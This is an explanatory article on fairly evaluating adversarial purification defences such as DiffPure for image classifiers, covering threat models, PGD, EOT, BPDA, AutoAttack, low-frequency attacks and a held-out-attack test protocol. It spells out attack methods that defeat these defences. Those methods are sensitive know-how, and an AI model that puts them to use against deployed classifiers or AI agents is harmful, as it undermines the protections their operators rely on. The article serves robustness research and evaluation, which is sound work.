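# How to evaluate adversarial purification defences fairly

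## What does a purification defence do, and what do tests of it measure?

Adversarial purification protects a machine-learning model from inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. A separate component, the purifier, transforms every input before the model receives it. This is meant to remove the malicious changes and leave the content alone. Most purifiers are generative models, which have learned what ordinary data look like from many examples. Most research on purifiers concerns image classifiers. Researchers rank purifiers by their accuracy on attacked inputs, their accuracy on ordinary inputs and their running time.

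The best-known purifier is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) treats it as the standard diffusion-based defence for images. Nie and colleagues found that a classifier protected by DiffPure still labelled about 70% of attacked images correctly. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) reduced accuracy under attack to close to zero for such defences, and they attribute much of the defences' earlier success to flaws in testing.

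### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by shifting the numbers that encode a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the two pictures, which look the same to a person, and reports that the classifier was 57.7% confident that the original was a panda and 99.3% confident that the altered version was a gibbon.

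The direction of each shift came from the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to the image, J the loss, θ the classifier's parameters, x the image and y its correct label. Random noise of the same size does little harm because its effects mostly cancel, but shifts that all push the same way add up. If part of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs with weights of average size m, such shifts change the sum by εmn, and n can exceed 100,000 for an ordinary photograph. The altered image can still fool a classifier after being printed. OpenAI describes a picture printed on ordinary paper and photographed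 with a smartphone, in which a classifier mistook a washer for a safe.

### Threat models

No classifier can withstand an attacker who may do anything, because the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. A test therefore needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

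In most tests of purifiers, any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker. A perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the attacker's change to an image, and a norm defines how that size is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single colour value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps between dark and full brightness, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm measures the length of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares), so a budget in this norm allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny one to all of them. A budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in the other. On a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that Nie and colleagues used on the same images.

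Real attackers need not keep their changes small, and Carlini and colleagues concede that tests which limit the size of changes match real threats poorly. They justify these tests by arguing that a system that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

The remaining part is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole defended system, including its parameters. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the system's internals and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, which in tests of purifiers often means knowing the classifier but being unaware of the purifier. Whether the attacker knows about the purifier can decide the result. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports an example with AI agents that read web pages as images. With JPEG compression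 as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker unaware of the compression and 8.3% against one who knew about it.

White-box tests are the usual choice because they permit the strongest attacks, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that the strongest attacks give the most accurate measurement. An older reason comes from security engineering, where Kerckhoffs' principle is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, since nobody can count on keeping the design secret. Fresh random numbers are an accepted exception, because the attacker cannot predict them even if they know the distribution.

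### The purifier, the classifier and DiffPure

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write a defended system of this kind as f(g(x)). The purifier g processes the input x, and the classifier f receives only the result. For ordinary images, g(x) should stay close to x, or f will no longer classify them correctly. The attacker looks for a change δ within the budget that makes f(g(x + δ)) a wrong label.

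DiffPure builds g from a diffusion model, the type of generative model behind many image generators. Such a model learns by estimating the noise in images to which its developers have added varying amounts of it. DiffPure takes an existing model and uses it as follows:

1. Add noise. The purifier mixes the input with Gaussian noise, an independent random number for every colour value: x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise. The time t* runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (practically nothing but noise), and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows.

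2. Denoise. Starting from x(t*), the purifier works back to t = 0 in many small steps. At each step a neural network estimates the direction in which more probable images lie, and the purifier moves the image a little that way and adds a little fresh noise.

3. Classify. An ordinary classifier, with no special training against attacks, labels the result.

For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, Nie and colleagues mostly set t* to 0.1. With the noise schedule that *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives for such models, α is then about 0.90. The image keeps 95% of its strength, and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change a value by up to 0.06 on that scale, so the noise at each pixel is about five times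 as large as the perturbation. The outline of a horse or a truck remains recoverable because it spans hundreds of pixels. These figures suggest that the attack is gone, but they do not prove it, because adversarial changes also work by adding up over thousands of values.

Nie and colleagues support the idea with a theorem. It shows that adding noise reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the distributions of clean and attacked images. The theorem does not establish how much of the difference remains at t* = 0.1.

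Choosing t* means trading off removing the perturbation against preserving the image's content. At t* = 0 the purifier leaves the attacked image unchanged. With slightly more noise, much of the perturbation survives, and the denoiser can reproduce it as if it were part of the picture. Too much noise also erases the content, so the noisy image could have come from many different originals, and the denoiser may return a clean, plausible picture of the wrong thing. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Nie and colleagues, accuracy on unattacked images fell steadily as t* grew, whereas accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. Raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised accuracy under one of the attacks from 77.43% to 81.40%.

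Earlier purifiers used other generative models. Defense-GAN (2018) used a generative adversarial network, an image generator trained against a second network that separates real images from generated ones. Energy-based purifiers moved an image step by step towards regions that a learned function marks as probable.

The main alternative to purification leaves the input alone and changes the classifier. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, chooses the parameters θ to solve

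min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of permitted changes, L is the loss and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack on the current classifier, and the outer minimum is training on whatever the attack found. The finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one. On the other hand, training is expensive, the developer has to fix S beforehand, and robustness to changes outside S is often poor. With a purifier nobody has to retrain the classifier or choose an attack in advance, but every input takes longer to process.

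### The standard attacks

An attacker who knows both f and g can search for δ by following the gradient, as in the panda case. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this repeatedly:

xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ + η · sign ∇ₓ L(f(g(xᵢ)), y) )

Here η is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The attacker starts at the original image or a random point near it, computes the gradient, takes a step, projects, and repeats. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 rounds.

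Mądry and colleagues had reason to trust PGD as a test of robustness. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it repeatedly reached similar loss values, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not find changes that do much more damage. But they ran these experiments on classifiers with no purifier. A diffusion purifier puts randomness and a long chain of network passes between the pixels and the loss, and both make a useful gradient harder to obtain.

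Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles the purifier's randomness. The attacker runs the purifier several times on the same input, often 20, and averages the gradients so that each attack step works against a typical run. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles purifiers whose gradient is missing or impractical to compute. The attacker runs the purifier g as usual in the forward pass but replaces it with a simple function, often the identity, when computing the gradient. Since g(x) ≈ x, the gradient of f at the purified image roughly approximates the true gradient through both g and f.

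Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack because of a different worry, that testers tune their attacks badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* combines four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes and different loss functions, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and a random search that uses only the model's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

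AutoAttack suits deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same input. To adapt it for randomised classifiers, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and dropped the attack that looks for the smallest successful change, because its results lie so close to the border between two labels that a little randomness undoes them. Papers on diffusion purifiers now often use PGD with EOT instead. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), for instance, uses 200 PGD steps with 20 EOT samples, on the grounds that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of these defences. It keeps AutoAttack for comparisons with adversarial training.

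### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and latency

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the defended system labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Latency is the time from input to answer.

None of these means much alone. If a purifier replaced every image with the same grey square, no perturbation could affect the classifier's output, but the classifier would label only one CIFAR-10 image in ten correctly. Robust accuracy, measured under the worst attack, cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. An undefended classifier's robust accuracy is often 0%, as it was under AutoAttack in the test in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026).

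Researchers often give latency as a multiple of the undefended classifier's time. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) reports multiples from 2 to 518 for nine defences that do extra computation on each input, including several purifiers. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time tasks.

Slow defences also make robust accuracy harder to measure well. An attack with 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples purifies each test image 4,000 times. If one purification takes 100 denoising steps, the attack needs 400,000 network passes per image, not counting gradient computation. Some evaluations therefore leave defences out. For example, *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) omits one purifier from its strongest test because each run of that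 defence needs three diffusion passes.

More often, testers use fewer images. The usual datasets are CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a budget of 4/255. Nie and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the full test sets but robust accuracy on 512 randomly chosen images. At an accuracy near 70%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. They tested most of the rival defences on the same 512 images, which removes some of the chance variation from the comparison.

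### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Sampling error can push a result either way. The error that comes from a weak attack goes in one direction only. The robust accuracy that a user cares about is the share of images for which every permitted change leaves the label right. Nobody can try every change, so a test measures the share for which the particular changes that the attack found leave the label right. Any image that belongs to the first group also belongs to the second, but an image can be in the second merely because the attack missed the change that would have worked. Hence, on any given set of images,

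true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

If a purifier's outputs are random, the evaluator must also decide what counts as a correct label when runs disagree. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas the defender would have to show that no attack can succeed.

A classifier's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which attack is used. One CIFAR-10 classifier that Croce and Hein tested kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack in their bundle and 0% under the second. Under the first attack alone, it would have ranked as the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier they tested. Another kept 79.67% under the first attack and 40.22% under all four together. They traced this second drop to the classifier being so confident that its gradient came out as exactly zero for almost every pixel value, which left PGD with no direction to follow.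 Dividing the classifier's outputs by a constant made the attack work again without changing any of the classifier's decisions. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them.

DiffPure has a similar history. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, ahead of the 65.24% they listed for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size without extra training data. Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure with PGD and EOT at the same perturbation budget. They measured 74.38% using Nie and colleagues' method of computing gradients, and 46.84% using a different method. Both runs tested the same defence, so the lower figure is the better estimate of its robustness, and at that figure DiffPure no longer leads adversarial training.

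A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that no change within the budget can alter the label. Researchers have derived such proofs, called certificates, for some diffusion purifiers. According to Kassis and colleagues, these certificates hold only under restrictive conditions, such as small ℓ2 changes and thousands of random samples per input, which makes them impractical for most uses.

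## What does it mean to call a purifier attack-agnostic, and how can the claim be tested?

Developers often present purifiers as defences that need no prior knowledge of the attack. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, describe purification as a possible answer to "unseen threats", and Blau, Ganz and colleagues put the idea into the title of a 2022 paper, *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense Using Diffusion Models*. The word "attack-agnostic" can stand for four different claims:

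- The developers trained the purifier without adversarial examples.
- They chose its settings, such as the noise level, without looking at any attack.
- The purifier works in every norm and against every kind of change.
- It works even when the attacker knows about it and designs the attack accordingly.

Readers can check how a purifier was trained and tuned in its developers' description of the method, but only attacks can show how widely it works and whether it withstands an informed attacker. A purifier can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) attacked a purifier that follows the design of Blau and colleagues and uses an existing diffusion model. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35.5% under an ℓ∞ attack that took the whole purifier into account.

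### Which purifiers learned from attacks

DiffPure's diffusion model learned from clean images alone. TARO, the purifier of Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, also relies on such a model, and they call it zero-shot for that reason. It denoises two noisy copies of the input. The heavily noised copy gives a coarse image c, which has lost much of the attack along with some detail. The lightly noised copy gives a fine image f, which keeps more of both. TARO then moves the input a little towards

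c + γ(f − c)

and repeats the procedure, 20 times in most of the experiments. At γ = 1 the target is simply the fine image. Higher values exaggerate the difference between the fine image and the coarse one.

Several recent purifiers do learn from attacks. Li and colleagues start from an ordinary diffusion model and train it further for 30,000 steps. At each step they generate a perturbation δ with three rounds of PGD, within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and choose it so that the classifier mislabels the denoised image. They then add noise and train the network to remove the perturbation too. Their model, ADBM, minimises

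E ‖ ε + c(t)·δ − ε̂ ‖²

where ε is the added noise, ε̂ is the network's estimate and c(t) is a weight that shrinks to zero as the noise level t does. The classifier itself stays fixed, but the procedure otherwise resembles adversarial training, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, train a faster purifier with the same kind of target, using perturbations from 100 rounds of PGD against one classifier. *AMRM-Pure* describes a purifier built on a model that hides parts of an image and reconstructs them from the rest. The basic version adjusts the input until the reconstruction improves. A second version, RAMRM-Pure, gets further training with a classification loss under ℓ∞ attacks.

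AAOpt, an earlier method by Wesego and Rooshenas, takes a different route. It leaves the image model alone and trains a second model on generated attacks, which learns what adversarial perturbations look like. To purify an input, AAOpt searches for an image x that is probable in itself and differs from the input in a way typical of attacks:

minimise −log p(x) − λ · log q(x − input)

Here p is the image model, q the model of perturbations and λ the weight of the latter.

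For ADBM, DBLP and RAMRM-Pure, ℓ∞ attacks are therefore seen, and attacks in other norms are unseen. An attack can also be unfamiliar because it targets a different classifier. Li and colleagues trained ADBM with one classifier and then used it to protect a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. ADBM kept most of its advantage over DiffPure. Its robust accuracy, averaged over three norms, was 43.2%, compared with 39.5% for DiffPure and 45.1% for an ADBM trained with the transformer itself.

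### How settings let attack knowledge in

A purifier trained only on clean images still has settings that its developer must choose, such as DiffPure's noise level t*. More noise lowers clean accuracy, so a developer who looked only at clean images would set t* to zero, which switches the purifier off. Any reason to add noise has to come from the attack, through either tests on attacked images or an assumption about how large the perturbation will be.

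The best noise level may also depend on the attack. In tests by Nie and colleagues, robust accuracy peaked at a moderate noise level, but Li and colleagues used a stronger attack and found that robust accuracy rose with noise over the whole range they tried.

A single number, γ, can greatly change TARO's robust accuracy. Wesego and Rooshenas varied it on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Raising γ from 1.5 to 3 lowered accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 87.0% to 55.8%. Under the ℓ2 attack, the best value was 2, not 1.5.

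In their main comparison they kept γ at 1.4 for both norms. The two-copy version of TARO scored 88.3% under the ℓ∞ attack and 69.2% under the ℓ2 attack. DiffPure went the other way in the same comparison, from 51.3% to 82.1%, so the ℓ2 attack was not simply the harder one. Wesego and Rooshenas then added a term that penalises disagreement between the coarse and the fine image, and the ℓ2 result rose to 89.0%. (All of these figures come from attacks with approximate gradients. A stricter ℓ∞ test on 128 images, with gradients through the whole purification, left TARO at 71.1%.)

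The penalty may well be a real improvement. In the experiments that varied γ, it gave 87.8% and 89.1% in the two norms, with γ = 1.5 for both. But the ℓ2 results had shown the need for the penalty, so ℓ2 attacks no longer counted as unseen for the new version.

Wesego and Rooshenas also changed the noise range to suit the attack. The range started at 0.25 for the PGD tests, where TARO's clean accuracy was 93.4%, and at 0.5 for the BPDA tests, where it was 90.6%. Someone deploying a purifier cannot make this adjustment, because they don't know which attack is coming. Wesego and Rooshenas list the need to choose settings for each threat model among TARO's limitations.

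Choosing one number on attacked images, as DiffPure does, reveals far less about an attack than ADBM's 30,000 training steps, so it would be unfair to class the two together. Still, "zero-shot" describes only how TARO's image model was trained, and how its settings were chosen should be reported separately.

### Accuracy under unseen attacks

Li and colleagues tested defences on CIFAR-10 in three norms, with fixed budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 1 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a budget of 12 would let an attacker change every colour value in the image by about 1/255, or change 12 values across the full range. They attacked purifiers with 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples, and adversarially trained classifiers with AutoAttack. The table combines their results with those from *DBLP* and *AMRM-Pure*. Figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

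| Defence | Attacks used in training | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained classifier | ℓ∞ | 70.7 | 8.5 | 29.0 |
| DiffPure | none | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | ℓ∞ | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| DBLP | ℓ∞ | 58.4 | 64.4 | 59.4 |
| RAMRM-Pure | ℓ∞ | 63.9 | 65.1 | 69.6 to 75.5 |

The adversarially trained classifier does best under the attack it trained on and far worse under the others. Li and colleagues found the same pattern on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where one such classifier kept 50.3% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 3.9% under ℓ1 attacks. DiffPure kept 22.2% and 55.5%. This is the best evidence that purifiers defend against a broad range of attacks. They are less accurate than the classifier under the attack it trained on, but they do not depend on a particular norm in the same way.

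Budgets in different norms are not equivalent, so the purifiers' higher ℓ1 and ℓ2 scores do not show that unseen attacks are harmless. DiffPure, which was not trained on any attack, also scores higher under those norms. It is more useful as a baseline for measuring what attack training adds. ADBM gains 5.5 points over it under ℓ∞ attacks, 5.3 under ℓ1 and 2.5 under ℓ2. Results vary by about two points between runs, so the ℓ2 gain may be chance, but the ℓ1 gain suggests that ADBM learned something more general than the ℓ∞ attack. *AMRM-Pure* allows a similar comparison with a smaller classifier, where the further training raised accuracy from 50.6% to 62.1% under ℓ∞ attacks and from 64.5% to 73.6% under ℓ2 attacks.

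The newest results are less certain than they look in the table. *AMRM-Pure* gives three different ℓ2 figures for RAMRM-Pure with the same stated attack, budget and classifier, so the table gives a range. Huang and colleagues do not state ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets with their results. Their figures for DiffPure and ADBM match those of Li and colleagues exactly, so the comparison is sound only if they attacked DBLP with the same budgets and equal strength.

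Norm budgets also don't cover many of the ways an image can be changed. On the ImageNet subset, Li and colleagues tried four attacks without a norm budget, two of which use a diffusion model to alter the image. DiffPure kept between 30.1% and 71.9% accuracy, and ADBM did slightly better against each attack. The attacks were varied, but the attackers knew nothing about the purifier, so the results don't show how well either defence would withstand an informed attacker.

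StAdv, another attack of this type, moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against it. Kassis and colleagues later tried it on a version of the defence that takes a majority vote over several purifications, and found that it could not succeed without visible distortion.

### When one image faces several attacks

Huang and colleagues rank defences by their average over the three norms, on which DBLP scores 60.7% and ADBM 53.5%. But under ℓ2 attacks alone, DBLP scores lower than both ADBM and DiffPure.

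Averaging causes a more serious problem, because an attacker can choose the attack. Suppose a tester runs three attacks on the same 100 images and each leaves 60 correct. The average is 60%, but the number of images that withstand all three attacks depends on how much the attacks' successes overlap. If all three succeed on the same 40 images, 60 images survive. If the successes are independent, about 22 survive (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If the successes overlap as little as possible, none survive, because 120 successes are enough to cover all 100 images.

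In general, when attack i leaves a share aᵢ of the images correct, the share that withstands every attack satisfies

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − aᵢ)) ≤ share ≤ min aᵢ

For the adversarially trained classifier in the table, the average is 36.1%, but at most 8.5% of images can withstand all three norms. That upper limit is 42.2% for DiffPure, 47.7% for ADBM and 58.4% for DBLP. The lower limit is zero for all four defences. Measured by the share of images that withstand all three norms, the purifiers may lead adversarial training by more than the averages suggest, or not at all, and we can't tell which from the published percentages.

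The tester can check whether a purifier is attack-agnostic by recording the outcome for each image under each attack and counting an image as correct only if every attack fails. AutoAttack already does this for its four attacks within a single norm. The tester must run all the attacks on the same images and use one fixed rule for turning a purifier's random outputs into a label.

### Low-frequency attacks

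Most attacks change each pixel value separately, which produces a fine speckle. The noise that a diffusion purifier adds is also independent from pixel to pixel, and it hides speckle well. Kassis and colleagues therefore looked for changes that vary slowly across the image, which are called low-frequency changes in signal processing. They adapted a method for removing watermarks from images. It works as follows:

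1. The attacker changes the image directly, as in an ordinary attack.

2. A chain of filters smooths the result. Each filter replaces a pixel by a weighted average of its neighbours, and every pixel has its own set of weights. The attacker can thus smooth heavily where the eye will not notice and lightly elsewhere.

3. The attacker adjusts the direct changes and the filter weights together, using gradients through the purifier and the classifier.

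A limit on visible difference replaces the norm budget. The method measures this difference with LPIPS, a score that compares how a trained neural network responds to two images. For an original x and an altered image x′, the attacker minimises

loss(x′) + c · max(LPIPS(x, x′) − 0.05, 0)

where the loss is low when the defended system is wrong, and c sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero as long as the images differ by less than 0.05. The attacker discards any result above that limit.

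Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure and a related purifier with several classifiers, using 256 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used majority voting, which favours the defence. Accuracy under the low-frequency attack was still between 0% and 3.13% (at most eight of 256 images). For one ImageNet classifier behind DiffPure, accuracy was 29.7% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 and 0% under the low-frequency attack, with the same voting rule. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier did no better, with 0.78% accuracy.

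These changes can fall outside the budget for which anyone claimed robustness, since a smooth change of colour can move many values by more than 8/255. The low-frequency attack therefore does not test a claim that a purifier keeps a certain accuracy within 8/255. Kassis and colleagues defend the attack on the grounds that the changes remain imperceptible, that earlier work had established the limit of 0.05, and that researchers already accept StAdv, which has no norm budget either, as a test of diffusion purifiers. Their defence is convincing against a claim that a purifier works whatever the attack, because that claim sets no norm budget.

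The attack's strength is harder to judge. Kassis and colleagues point out that visibly altered images would count as successes if the limit were too generous, and they used only one measure of visibility. Their norm-bounded and low-frequency attacks also had different limits, so the fall from 29.7% to zero could come from the smoothness of the changes, a larger permitted change, or both. A tester could separate the two effects by running an ordinary pixel-by-pixel attack under the same LPIPS limit.

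Some purifiers appear to survive the low-frequency attack. Wesego and Rooshenas ran it on CIFAR-10 and also measured 0% for DiffPure, but AAOpt kept 85.4%, and AAOpt combined with TARO kept 90.1%. They used only 64 images in each of three trials because of the computation required. Both surviving defences contain the model that learned from generated attacks, and the comparison does not include TARO's zero-shot version. The result therefore supports the claim that these two purifiers work against a broad range of attacks, but it does not show that a purifier can do so without learning from attacks.

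### A test with held-out attacks

Machine-learning researchers normally keep some data aside, so that they can test a model on examples that played no part in building it. The same can be done with attacks:

1. Before tuning the purifier, divide the attacks into a development group and a held-out group. The groups should differ in the kind of change. A purifier trained on ℓ∞ PGD has not met a new kind of change when it faces AutoAttack in the same norm. A developer might work with ℓ∞ attacks and hold out ℓ1, ℓ2, spatial and low-frequency ones.

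2. Train the purifier and choose every setting with the development group alone, or with no attacks at all. Write down which attacks played a part in which choice.

3. Freeze the purifier. The noise level, the number of steps and any extra terms must stay the same for all attacks.

4. Run each held-out attack against the complete defended system, on the same images and with a stated limit on the change.

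5. Report accuracy under each attack and the share of images that withstand all of them.

6. Run the same attacks on a version of the purifier that has had no attack training, and on an adversarially trained classifier.

The unmodified version is needed because some attacks are harder for every defence. When Huang and colleagues tested DBLP on ImageNet with an attack that uses a diffusion model, accuracy was 63.0% with the type of classifier used in DBLP's training and 38.2% with a vision transformer. DiffPure's accuracy also fell, from 53.8% to 16.6%, although neither type of classifier was used in its training. DBLP's drop is therefore not enough to show that it generalises poorly to a new classifier.

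Once a held-out attack's result leads the developer to change the purifier, the attack belongs to the development group, as the ℓ2 attack did for TARO. Li and colleagues came close to this test, since they trained on ℓ∞ attacks only and used the same noise level and number of steps in all three norms. However, they did not report the share of images that withstood attacks in all three norms.

Passing the test would show that a purifier works against several kinds of attack that its developers had not used, but the purifier could still fail against others.

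### Purifiers trained on other images

A purifier trained without adversarial examples still depends on its training images. Du and colleagues trained diffusion purifiers on three image datasets and used each purifier to protect the same CIFAR-10 classifier. They attacked 510 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications of each image.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
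|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 35.5% |
| CINIC-10 | 90.4% | 37.9% |
| Photographs of food | 82.8% | 7.7% |

CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with pictures from ImageNet, so it is not very different from CIFAR-10. Its lead of 2.4 points amounts to 12 images, too few to show that the wider collection helps. The food photographs are a real change of subject, and with them clean accuracy fell by 8 points and robust accuracy by 28. Someone who tested this purifier only on clean images would notice a modest drop in accuracy but miss the near-total loss of protection.

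## Must the tester's attacks be designed against the defence itself?

Researchers call an attack adaptive if the tester designed it against the whole defended system, including the purifier. A tester can instead attack the classifier alone, which takes less work, and then pass the altered images through the purifier.

Robust accuracy depends on whether any permitted change δ makes f(g(x + δ)) wrong. An attack on the classifier alone looks instead for a δ that makes f(x + δ) wrong. The changes it finds usually depend on fine detail, which almost any purifier disturbs, so the attack can fail even if many other changes within the same budget would have worked.

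In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke a series of newly published defences by fitting their attacks to each one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues did the same to thirteen more, whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. So running an adaptive attack isn't enough unless the attack is a good one.

### Nine defences tested again

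Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences against a white-box attacker. Seven purify the input, and the other two adjust the classifier's internal values. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 unless stated otherwise. "Classifier alone" means the same classifier without the defence, and the last column compares running times with and without the defence.

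| What the defence does | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the image until altered copies of it get the same answer (SOAP) | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Adjusts the image until a second network takes it for a clean one (ATLD+) | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Adds noise and removes it with an energy-based model (ADP) | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
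| Corrects the classifier's internal values (budget 2/255) | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Raises the classifier's confidence in its first answer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Adjusts the image to lower the score of an attack detector (AID-Purifier) | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Adjusts the image to restore structure learned from natural images | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Adds a layer designed to settle on stable values (SODEF) | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
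| Raises the classifier's loss for all ten classes at once | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |

All nine reported figures were too high, by between 5 and 52 points. (For the fourth defence, the developers had claimed 50%. The 34.5% is what Croce and colleagues measured when they repeated the developers' test on their own copy.)

SOAP's 51.02% came from an attack that took a single gradient step against the classifier alone. In the developers' tests, this attack often did more damage than PGD. That should have been a warning, because a working PGD attack should do at least as well as one step. Croce and colleagues attacked the whole system, averaging the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images that SOAP produces while it purifies. This pushed every stage of the purification towards a wrong label. After 1,000 steps, accuracy was 3.7%.

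ADP is an early relative of DiffPure. Its developers ran an adaptive attack, but they replaced the purifier with the identity function when computing gradients. This was unnecessary, since ADP consists of ordinary network passes whose gradient can be computed directly. An attack using that gradient, averaged over 200 random runs per step, lowered accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7%.

One defence changes the image to raise the classifier's confidence in the label it has already chosen, so it cannot make the classifier more robust even in principle. It can still defeat an attack that relies on confidence scores, because the scores hardly change from one image to the next. Croce and colleagues tested it with RayS, an attack that uses only the final label, and measured 66.6% accuracy under attack both with and without the defence.

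Some of the errors came from a default in AutoAttack, which returns the original image when it fails to fool a classifier. Against a robust classifier it fails on most images, so a tester who passes its output to the defended system is mostly testing clean images. SODEF scored 60.9% in a test of this kind, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues always passed on the altered images, including those that had not fooled the classifier without the defence.

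### Why the classifier alone belongs in the table

Five of the nine defences used a classifier that was already robust. One of the five made no difference to the classifier's accuracy, and the other four lowered it. Three of these losses were only one or two points, which may be too little to prove harm, but AID-Purifier lost 5.5 points. One purifier had 58.4% robust accuracy and took 407 times as long to run as the classifier alone. Without the classifier's own accuracy for comparison, a reader would credit the purifier with protection that came entirely from the classifier.

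The comparison can also favour a purifier. ADP protected an ordinary classifier that had 0% robust accuracy by itself, so all of its 33.7% robust accuracy is a real gain, by far the largest in the study. But several classifiers in the same table reach 50% to 67% without a purifier.

A weak classifier makes a purifier look more useful than it is. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, AID-Purifier raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1% under a perturbation budget of 12/255. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training gives a classifier more than 40% robust accuracy on the same task without a purifier. A complete table therefore needs results for the protected classifier with and without the purifier, and for a well-trained robust classifier.

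### Attackers who do not know the purifier

The main objection to adaptive attacks is that they assume too much of the attacker. A company can keep its purifier secret, and many attackers will run a published attack on a public classifier. A grey-box test measures how well the purifier protects against these attackers.

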